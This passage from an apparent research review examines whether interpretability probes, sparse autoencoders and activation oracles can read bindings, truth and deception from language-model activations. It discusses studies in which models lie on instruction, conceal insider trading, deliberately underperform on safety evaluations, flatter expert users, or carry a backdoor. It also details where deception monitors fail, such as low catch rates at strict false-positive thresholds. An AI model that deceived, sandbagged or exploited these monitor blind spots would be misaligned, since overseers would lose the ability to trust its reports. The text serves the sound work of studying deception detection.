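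An attack that changed how the model binds names to attributes could also fool the probe. Gender stereotypes seem to have this effect. When the input described people in occupations unusual for their gender, the binding measure was biased towards the stereotype, though less than the model's answers were.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models (2021)* used an earlier method that could handle propositions about things that change. It used texts in which people pour and mix liquids in beakers. It wrote each candidate proposition as a sentence, such as one giving the amount and colour of liquid in the second beaker, and encoded the sentence with the language model. A trained classifier then compared these encodings with the activations at the words that first described each beaker, and chose one final state for that beaker. This method needs no separate binding step,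 but the researcher has to list every candidate in advance.

### Longer lists and changing facts

With three people, the similarity measure of Feng and colleagues did not clearly distinguish the second from the third. A product can fail this way if, for example, the three binding IDs lie along a line at −1, 1 and 3. The second country's products with the three names are then −1, 1 and 3, so the algorithm assigns the country to the third person. The actual subspace has more dimensions, but the researchers found that it partly reflects word order.

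*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, finds a low-dimensional subspace that encodes the order of the pairs. Moving an activation along this subspace makes the model pair an entity with a different attribute. An ID may therefore be closer to "second pair in the list" than to an arbitrary tag. This is compatible with the test in which Feng and Steinhardt moved the names, because the model could work out the order early and store it in activations that later changes to the position information don't affect.

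*Mixing Mechanisms (2025)* finds that retrieval by order becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, where models supplement it in two ways. A model asked who loves pie may find Ann through the word "pie", which is bound to her, or through a pointer that leads directly to "Ann". A probe that reads only the order would therefore miss part of what determines the answer, and it would miss more as the list grows. High accuracy on texts about two people is weak evidence that a probe would work on a long document.

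Facts that change are even harder to read from activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes? (2026)* used texts about seven boxes whose contents change, and trained 100 yes-or-no probes, one for each possible object. With these probes, it found no consistent record of all the boxes at the last token in Llama-3.1-70B. The model may have stored the information in a form that linear probes can't read. Or it may leave each change at the words that describe it and combine the changes only when a question requires it, in which case no single activation would hold the current state of every box.

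A model doesn't need to pair words in the text to recall relations it learned in training, such as which city is the capital of France. Researchers have proposed that a model computes each such relation with one matrix and one added vector, so the same matrix and vector would give the capital of any country. McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya, in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, say the evidence for this shows some, but imperfect, generalisation.

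### Squares and colours on an Othello board

A researcher who already knows how a domain is structured can build that structure into the probe. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) does this for the Othello network, which was trained on 20 million games to predict legal moves. The ordinary linear probes are 99 percent accurate, but they use 192 separate directions, one for each of the three states ("mine", "yours" or empty) on each of the 64 squares. They don't represent the fact that "mine" means the same thing on every square.

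The new probe learns a vector for each square, a vector for each of the three states (which the paper calls colours) and a linear map that turns the activation into a binding matrix. It scores each pairing of a square and a colour by multiplying the square's vector, the binding matrix and the colour's vector, as in Smolensky's scheme. With 52 numbers in each square's vector and 2 in each colour's, it also reached 99 percent accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

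This comparison overstates how much structure the probe has found. Only differences between the three scores for a square affect the prediction, so two directions per square are enough. For 64 squares, that makes 128 directions and 65,536 parameters, even if the squares share no structure. As the researchers point out, the new probe can reproduce any set of linear probes exactly when it uses 64 numbers per square. The relevant saving is from 64 numbers per square to 52.

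The researchers also tested whether the 192 directions could be compressed into fewer dimensions. They applied a singular value decomposition to the linear probes, which keeps the dimensions in which the probes' weights vary most. With about as many parameters as the new probe, the compressed version was only 85 percent accurate. However, this method preserves the weights as closely as possible without optimizing for accuracy, and the researchers did not retrain the compressed version, which would have been a fairer comparison.

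The learned square vectors are better evidence. The researchers gave the probe no information about which squares are adjacent, yet about 60 percent of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54 percent of the variation in the similarity of their vectors. This figure was 24 percent when the researchers replaced the activations with sums of random vectors for the same boards, and 3 percent with random boards. The network's activations therefore contain some structure shared between squares that neither the probe's design nor typical Othello positions explain.

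To test whether the network uses this representation, Lee and colleagues edited the activations to change the colour of a square, then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the new board. It made almost no errors. However, ordinary linear probes did equally well, so the test doesn't show that the network uses separate vectors for squares and colours. They also tried many intervention strengths for each board, which makes success easier. They explicitly don't claim that the network computes tensor products.

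One could test the shared structure more directly by holding out one combination, such as "mine" on a particular square, from the training labels. The new probe could still combine that square's vector with the general vector for "mine", but separate linear probes would have no basis for predicting that combination.

### Reading keys and values

The tensor product of two vectors takes up far more numbers than the vectors themselves. Vector symbolic architectures avoid this with operations that keep every vector the same length. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, use one in which every concept is a random list of 4,096 numbers, each 1 or −1. To bind two concepts, one multiplies their lists number by number. Here is an example with only four numbers:

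| Vector | Value |
|---|---|
| Mexico | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| peso | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Mexico bound to peso | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| The bound vector times Mexico | (1, 1, −1, −1) = peso |

Multiplying by "Mexico" a second time undoes the binding, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. To represent several pairs, one adds their bound vectors and keeps only the sign of each number. This loses some information about each pair, but one can still recover "peso". With two pairs, the recovered vector has a cosine similarity of at least about 0.5 with the right concept and close to zero with unrelated concepts.

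The researchers gave language models analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", with the last word missing. The method takes the final token's activations from the layers in the second half of the network, sorts those layers into five groups, averages the activations within each group, and adds the averages together. It then trains a second network, the encoder, to turn this sum into the code for the complete analogy, in which Denmark is bound to krone and Mexico to peso. Multiplying the encoder's output by the code for "Mexico" should therefore give the code for "peso". The training data has 395,944 examples and 2,996 concepts.

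Bronzini and colleagues argue that learning a general code, instead of the final labels, makes it easier to separate what the model represents from what the probe has learned. This is doubtful for the pairing, because the researchers decide which words to bind when they construct the target codes, and the encoder learns to produce those codes. Even if the model's activation contained only an unordered list of the four words, the encoder could learn from the training examples that krone goes with Denmark. Testing the encoder on invented pairs that appear only in the prompt would show whether the pairing comes from the model.

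The code also can't represent the direction of a relation. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so "Anna" bound to "Ben" is identical to "Ben" bound to "Anna". Wattenberg and Viégas describe the standard remedy for a similar binary code, which is to rearrange the entries of one vector before binding. One could also bind each name to a role such as "debtor". Without a change like these, the probe can detect that two concepts belong together, but not who owes whom.

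### The truth of compound propositions

A proposition can be part of a larger one, as in "Oslo is in Norway and Lima is in Peru". Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, argue that language models represent the truth of such sentences compositionally. They report that one can decode the truth of each half of a conjunction independently of the truth of the whole, and that intervening on the representation of one half affects the truth value of the whole.

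The first result needs a stricter baseline than guessing. A conjunction is true only if both halves are, so if the four combinations of true and false are equally common, a probe that detects only whether the whole conjunction is true will be right about the first half 75 percent of the time. It will be wrong only when the first half is true and the second is false. The probe's position also matters, because a language model's activation at the end of the first half can't depend on the second half. A reading of the first half's truth taken there is therefore trivially independent of the second half's truth. Finding both truth values separately at the end of the sentence would be much more informative.

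An intervention on one half could affect the whole just by making the entire sentence look truer. If the model computes "and", changing the first half from false to true should change the verdict only when the second half is true, whereas if it computes "or", the same change should matter only when the second half is false. This pattern would be strong evidence of composition.

In *Truth is Universal*, Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) found two directions related to truth. One separates true statements from false ones in general, while the other separates them in the opposite order when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on statements without "not" learns a mixture of the two, so it can fail on negated statements, just as a probe for one part can fail when "exactly one" has a prominent direction.

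A truth direction may also represent something other than truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how such a direction can emerge in a one-layer toy model. In their training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so distinguishing them helps the model predict what comes next. In such data, the truth of a statement is hard to distinguish from the reliability of the text it appears in.

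A reliability signal could be mistaken for an understanding of "and", because one false half makes the whole sentence both false and less reliable. Sentences with "or" can separate truth from reliability, since "Lima is in Peru or Lima is in Norway" is true although half of it is false.

### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even if a probe correctly outputs "Carol lives in Italy", the output doesn't show what the model does with this proposition. The model might treat it as true, as a claim made in the text, or as a supposition. Philosophers use the term "propositional attitudes" for states such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that interpretability should aim to recover such attitudes and not just concepts. People mostly explain each other's actions by what they believe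 and want, and he expects such explanations to be central to understanding AI systems too. His long-term goal is "thought logging", which means recording all the relevant attitudes in a system over time.

Neither probes nor SAEs come close to this yet. A probe can target a whole proposition, but someone has to choose the proposition in advance, so probes are poorly suited to an open-ended log. SAEs don't require that choice, but they mostly find concepts, without showing how the concepts are related or whether the model believes the result. Chalmers also considers the reasoning that some models write out before answering, which consists of whole sentences but may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

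Propositional probes combine concepts into propositions without needing a separate probe for each proposition, but they don't identify the attitude taken toward it, such as belief or supposition. To test whether a probe responds to belief, one could put the same proposition into different sentences, such as "Greg wrongly thinks that Carol lives in Italy" and "Suppose that Carol lives in Italy". A probe for what the model takes to be true should distinguish these from the plain statement "Carol lives in Italy", while a probe that only matches names with countries would give the same output for all three.

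One objection to Chalmers's proposal is that language models have no beliefs or desires to find. He can accept that they may lack human ones, since the project only requires internal states that play a similar role. The project then needs a standard for how similar they have to be. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed that a belief representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model. The work on compound sentences is relevant to coherence, since a model that represents two statements as true should also represent their conjunction as true.

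An older objection is that networks may not store beliefs as separate items. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued this in 1990 using a small network trained to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur". Every answer depended on the same set of weights, so they saw no separate state that could be the belief that dogs have fur. This is a serious problem for listing everything a model believes, but less of a problem for logging what it is currently processing, because different propositions can still produce distinct activations. The binding experiments show that, in simple cases, researchers can change one pairing without changing the others.

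Other philosophers, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that what someone believes depends on which beliefs best make sense of their behaviour as a whole. If so, reading a model's activations could not by itself settle what the model believes. For example, after reading a Spanish story, the backdoored model gave the wrong occupation for Greg, while the probe often still found the right one. If a belief is an internal representation that the model can use, the probe is good evidence that the model knew Greg's occupation. On Davidson and Dennett's view, we would also have to check whether the model acts on the correct occupation in other situations, such as when someone asks in English or gives it a task that depends on Greg's job.

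## How well do the methods find concepts such as deception and harmful intent?

Deception involves a belief and an intention, two of the attitudes that probes and feature dictionaries can't yet identify. In the simplest case, a lie, the speaker asserts something, believes it is false, and intends the hearer to believe it. A test of a lie detector therefore needs examples in which one of these parts is missing.

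### Lies, errors and lines in a play

Suppose someone says that a car's brakes are fine:

| Speaker | Are they fine? | Does the speaker think so? | Does the speaker want the hearer to think so? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller who knows the brakes are worn | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seller who hasn't heard that a mechanic replaced the worn brakes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seller who trusts a faulty inspection | No | Yes | Yes | No |
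| Actor playing a dishonest seller | No | No | No | No |
| Honest seller of a sound car | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A detector of false statements would get three of these five cases wrong. It would miss the seller with the new brakes, and it would flag both the faulty inspection and the actor. A detector of statements the speaker doesn't believe would get only the actor wrong, so a test set without actors can't distinguish it from a detector of lies.

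The part about belief is itself composite, because it depends on both what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. A seller might say the brakes are fine while believing they are worn, or say they are worn while believing they are fine. If a model's activation represented the statement and the belief only as a sum of two vectors, one for each, no linear probe could separate both kinds of lie from the cases where statement and belief match. A linear probe that does separate them therefore suggests that the model has compared the statement with the information it has.

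The parts of harmful intent also occur separately. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless request that contains a violent word, and a novelist who intends no harm may ask the same question about poison as a murderer.

### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training pair uses the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's response instead of letting the model write its own. They then train a logistic probe to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. They leave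 out the last five tokens, so the probe's input from a sentence about blue whales ends before the word "largest" or "smallest".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probe scored above 0.96, which is impressive for a classifier trained on short facts. But it sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later researchers found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

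The reason may be that both halves of each training pair contain the same words and differ only in the instruction, so a probe can succeed by detecting an instruction to deceive. Such an instruction may cause the intention, which is one of the three parts of a lie, but it is not itself one of those parts.

A result in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) supports this suspicion. Kumar trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, using answers the models gave when told to be honest or dishonest. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer anyway. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 on the deceptive-labelled examples where the model had lied and 0.998 on those where it had not. So the probe detected either the instruction to be dishonest or an intention to lie that the model failed to carry out.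 Kumar allows for both, but the instruction is the simpler explanation.

A stricter test keeps the deceptive instruction in place and measures whether the probe can distinguish obedience from disobedience. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) ran this test with a game in which obeying meant answering falsely. Only two of the five test sets had enough examples of both, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. An AUROC of 0.080 means the probe ranked refusals to lie above actual lies more than nine times in ten. Two test sets are too few to estimate how well such probes work, but a reliable detector of lying would be unlikely to produce these scores.

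*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on sarcasm, on requests for "wrong answers only", and on characters such as a medieval peasant, who would naturally get modern facts wrong. In other prompts, the model had to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often produced many false positives, flagging responses as deceptive when the model had no apparent intention of misleading anyone.

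### One kind of deception or several?

Natarajan and colleagues applied the standard instruction pair to Gemma 2 9B and tested the resulting probe on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged only 0.689, and was 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say when asked neutrally.

They then wrote separate instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffs, white lies and forgeries. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, while a single probe chosen on separate examples reached 0.721. The higher figure is inflated because the researchers chose the probes by their scores on the same datasets. In a fairer test, they generated new scenarios for each kind of deception. Matching the probe to the kind of deception helped, but not reliably. The matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared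 with about three expected by chance.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5 percent. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But the instruction pair also defines the labels, so probes that only detect instructions would produce the same pattern. In one of their examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation and is asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, which suggests that the probe is detecting the instructions.

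Kumar tested transfer between three kinds of deception in the largest Gemma 3 model, with these AUROCs:

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs (MASK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs (MASK) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Kumar concludes that the model represents different kinds of deception in separate regions of activation space. That fits the scores near 0.5, which is about what a probe should score if it detects something unrelated to the new labels. It doesn't fit the score of 0.15, because that probe ranks honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones 85 percent of the time. The probe probably relies on a shortcut, a feature that went with deception in its training data but goes with honesty in the new data.

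Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because probes limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and Kumar's linear probes scored at least 0.998 on the same kind of data. The lower scores show only that the direction of greatest variation isn't the best one for detecting the label.

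Training on more varied data helps. Kumar's probes fell to chance when the 27-billion-parameter model answered in styles such as slang or pirate talk. After training on four of eight styles, they averaged 0.983 on the other four. But the labels still came from the instructions, so the probes may only have become more reliable at detecting instructions. Transfer between topics can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about different subjects, but every subject used the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

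Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, give a more hopeful picture. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to tell true statements from false ones in five areas: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained in one area worked well in the others. They mostly failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two further tests:

- In the sycophancy test, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.
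- In the other test, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectation.

It isn't clear that a lie detector should pass the second test, because a true statement that the speaker believes isn't a lie in the ordinary sense.

A single probe trained on data from all the areas and both further tests performed well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction that narrower training fails to find. But the direction could also be a sum of separate cues, one for each kind of data. Because the probe was trained on every kind, none is left for testing whether it transfers. The researchers also found that pushing activations along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while pushing along area-specific directions improved them. The model may therefore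 not use the general direction, even if it is a good detector. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that detecting deception well does not always mean being able to control it.

If probes fail because they pick up the wrong cues, restricting their inputs should help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) limited probes on Llama 3.1 8B to a few principal components of the training activations. With the right components, the probes transferred to three other deception datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. Choosing those components without labels from the new data is difficult. When a language model judged the components by their most and least activating examples, its choices closed 78 percent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best case on insider trading, but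 only 25 percent on deliberate underperformance. These results are good evidence that the activations contain something transferable, but weaker evidence that it can be found without labels from the new data.

### Who decides what counts as deception?

All these scores depend on labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai also co-wrote the original probe study.

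Some apparent deception may be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead when threatened. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned a response to the name. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. One could test whether the dog is trying to fool its owner by seeing if it gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical. Researchers would likewise have to change what a model's listener seems to know and see whether the model adapts.

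Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one MASK prompt, the model guards secret documents under the White House after a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that the documents were secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the descriptions of posture and voice suggest that the model was writing fiction and so wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

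Prompts may also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, it dropped its MASK characters almost every time they told it to stop role-playing. They suspect the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" would be an error, like that of the seller with the faulty inspection.

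One can avoid these problems by ignoring intention and looking only for statements that contradict the model's beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently in five samples, with no incentive to lie. Anything that contradicts this answer counts as a lie, even in role-play. The position paper with the medieval peasant labels such role-play falsehoods as honest. No detector can satisfy both definitions, so a score means little unless the reader knows which definition the test used.

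Checking what a model believes remains difficult. *Did you lie?* (2026) collected 64 prompts that induce lying and 64 that induce honesty, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers warn that role-play prompts might still make the model sincerely adopt the false belief, and they put more trust in models fine-tuned to lie about beliefs they can verify. Smith and colleagues argue that proposals of this kind still require researchers to confirm that the fine-tuned model holds the belief, which gets harder as the model gets better at hiding it.

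A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an explicit plan to deceive, which is enough to label the model's behaviour as deceptive. But if researchers rely on written reasoning alone, they will label all unstated deception as honest, and a probe that only detects explicit plans like these will look perfect.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), which argues that probes can catch deception that models don't verbalise, describes a test designed to rule this out. The researchers kept multiple-choice questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that favoured another answer. They sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get one response that followed the hint and one that didn't, and removed responses that mentioned the answer key. A probe can't pass by detecting the hint, because both responses in a pair come from the same prompt. This contrast is much better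 than one between honest and dishonest instructions, but it doesn't exclude a sincere change of mind, since an answer key is a good reason to revise an answer.

Even with perfect labels, there may be nothing for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program might have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because it finds each one just by searching for good moves. They don't think language models work quite this way, but deception could similarly be a pattern in behaviour without a common internal cause. If so, a probe's failure to transfer would be due to the concept people chose rather than a weakness of the probe.

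### A high score can hide many misses

A probe that runs continuously has to keep false positives rare, and AUROC doesn't measure how much it catches under that constraint. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that used tools under pressure. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive records at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent. Even a 1 percent false positive rate may be too high for long tasks. If errors on different turns were independent, an agent with 50 neutral turns would have about a 40 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

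The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the records. At most, the probe therefore detected GLM-4.7-Flash's recognition of deception in the text, not the agent's intention itself. That may be useful for monitoring, but it isn't evidence that one can find deception inside the model that commits it.

### Do dictionaries detect known concepts better?

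A feature dictionary might avoid some of these shortcuts because it learns its latents without deception labels, but dictionaries have mostly been worse than probes at detecting known concepts. Some comparisons test single latents, while others train a probe on many latents. If a single latent detects a concept reliably, the dictionary may have isolated it. Success with many latents is weaker evidence of this, because the probe can combine parts of the concept itself, just as it can when trained on the original activations.

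Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained a logistic probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The main baseline was a logistic probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations, and they also tried four other kinds of classifier.

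To imitate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked the best method for each task on validation data, first with SAE probes among the options and then without them. SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers expected dictionaries to help more in harder conditions, so they reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average. They also did worse than the plain logistic probe with up to half of the training labels corrupted, and they often generalised worse to altered test data.

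In one failure, a single latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Someone who tested it only in English could easily have concluded that it represented the concept of a living room.

The results for harmful intent were similar. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts still worked on prompts unlike their training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which is partly why the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

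*AxBench* (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using texts that a language model had written with or without each one. Four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts in Gemma 2 2B better than an SAE did, according to *Position*, the 2025 paper on the uses of feature dictionaries. *AxBench* also tested steering, or trying to make a model bring a concept into its answers. Researchers raised the activity of the SAE latent that best predicted the concept, then judged whether the answers were fluent, relevant and about the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than raising the latent's activity.

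Part of the problem in steering was the choice of latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and name latents, and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The dictionary evidently contained more useful directions than the first results suggested. But finding them required labels, which removes one of the main advantages of a dictionary over a probe.

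None of the three teams designed its comparison around composite concepts, where a dictionary could in principle have an advantage. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so a latent for "A and B" can make "exactly one of A and B" linearly readable even if the original activation is only a sum of vectors for A and B. The encoder can't add information, but it can put existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. The average results on 113 tasks don't show how often this happens.

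### Finding concepts nobody has named

*Position*, by Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues, argues that these benchmarks test dictionaries on the wrong task. When someone wants to detect or steer a concept they can already name, labelled examples or a prompt are usually enough. A dictionary is more useful for discovering which concepts matter, because it offers a list to choose from.

In the paper, researchers used this list to study news headlines. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and had a language model describe them. They treated each description as a hypothesis that they could check on labelled headlines. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, such as asking a language model for ideas. In another study, researchers examined a language model that had just finished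 a line of verse ending in "grab it". They found active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that ended the next line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and interventions confirmed it.

A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines can still suggest the right hypothesis, although it would be a bad detector. Once the researchers have labelled the headlines, they no longer need the latent.

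The argument holds up fairly well for composites. In speeches from the US Congress, a dictionary produced one latent that a language model described as "tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy" and another that it described as criticism of Congress for inaction. Few people would have thought to train a probe for either. But the dictionary won't necessarily have a latent for a particular composite that someone wants to find, such as criticism of Congress for tax cuts. It may have latents only for the parts, or a latent for the composite that misses some examples.

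A latent may exist only because merging two concepts made the dictionary sparser. That doesn't matter to someone studying speeches, as long as the pattern is really in the speeches, but it matters to someone studying the model, because the merged latent may not correspond to anything the model uses. The rhyming study needed interventions for that reason.

Discovery might help more modestly with deception, by showing what a probe has learned from a deception dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar with a dataset of human and AI-written text. One latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The dictionary wasn't essential, since the researchers could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and checking where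 it fired most. Still, if a latent for "pretend to be" were among the best predictors of deception, that would be a useful warning about what the probe had learned.

### Asking a language model about activations

Researchers can train a language model to answer questions about activations instead of training a new probe for every concept. *Activation Oracles* (2025) did this with four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It receives a plain-language question, with the original model's activations inserted at reserved positions in the prompt. Researchers could ask it whether Anna owes Ben money or whether the speaker intends to mislead the listener, without labelling examples of either.

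This makes oracles far more flexible than probes, but it also makes a correct answer harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Its standard training includes predicting the tokens before or after a set of activations. An oracle that answers that the speaker is lying may therefore have combined simpler concepts itself, as a probe does when it adds "yellow" and "shovel", but using an entire language model.

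Oracles also give vague or invented answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes reducing invented answers by asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that recur often enough. This should filter out random guesses, but not a mistake that the oracle makes every time. The oracle's stated confidence isn't a reliable check either, since it was almost useless for judging whether answers were correct when the researchers steered the oracle.

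An activation oracle's negative answers are no safer to trust than its positive ones. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, even when the activations contain them. If an oracle reports no intention to deceive, someone would still have to check, perhaps with a probe, whether the oracle can detect that intention.
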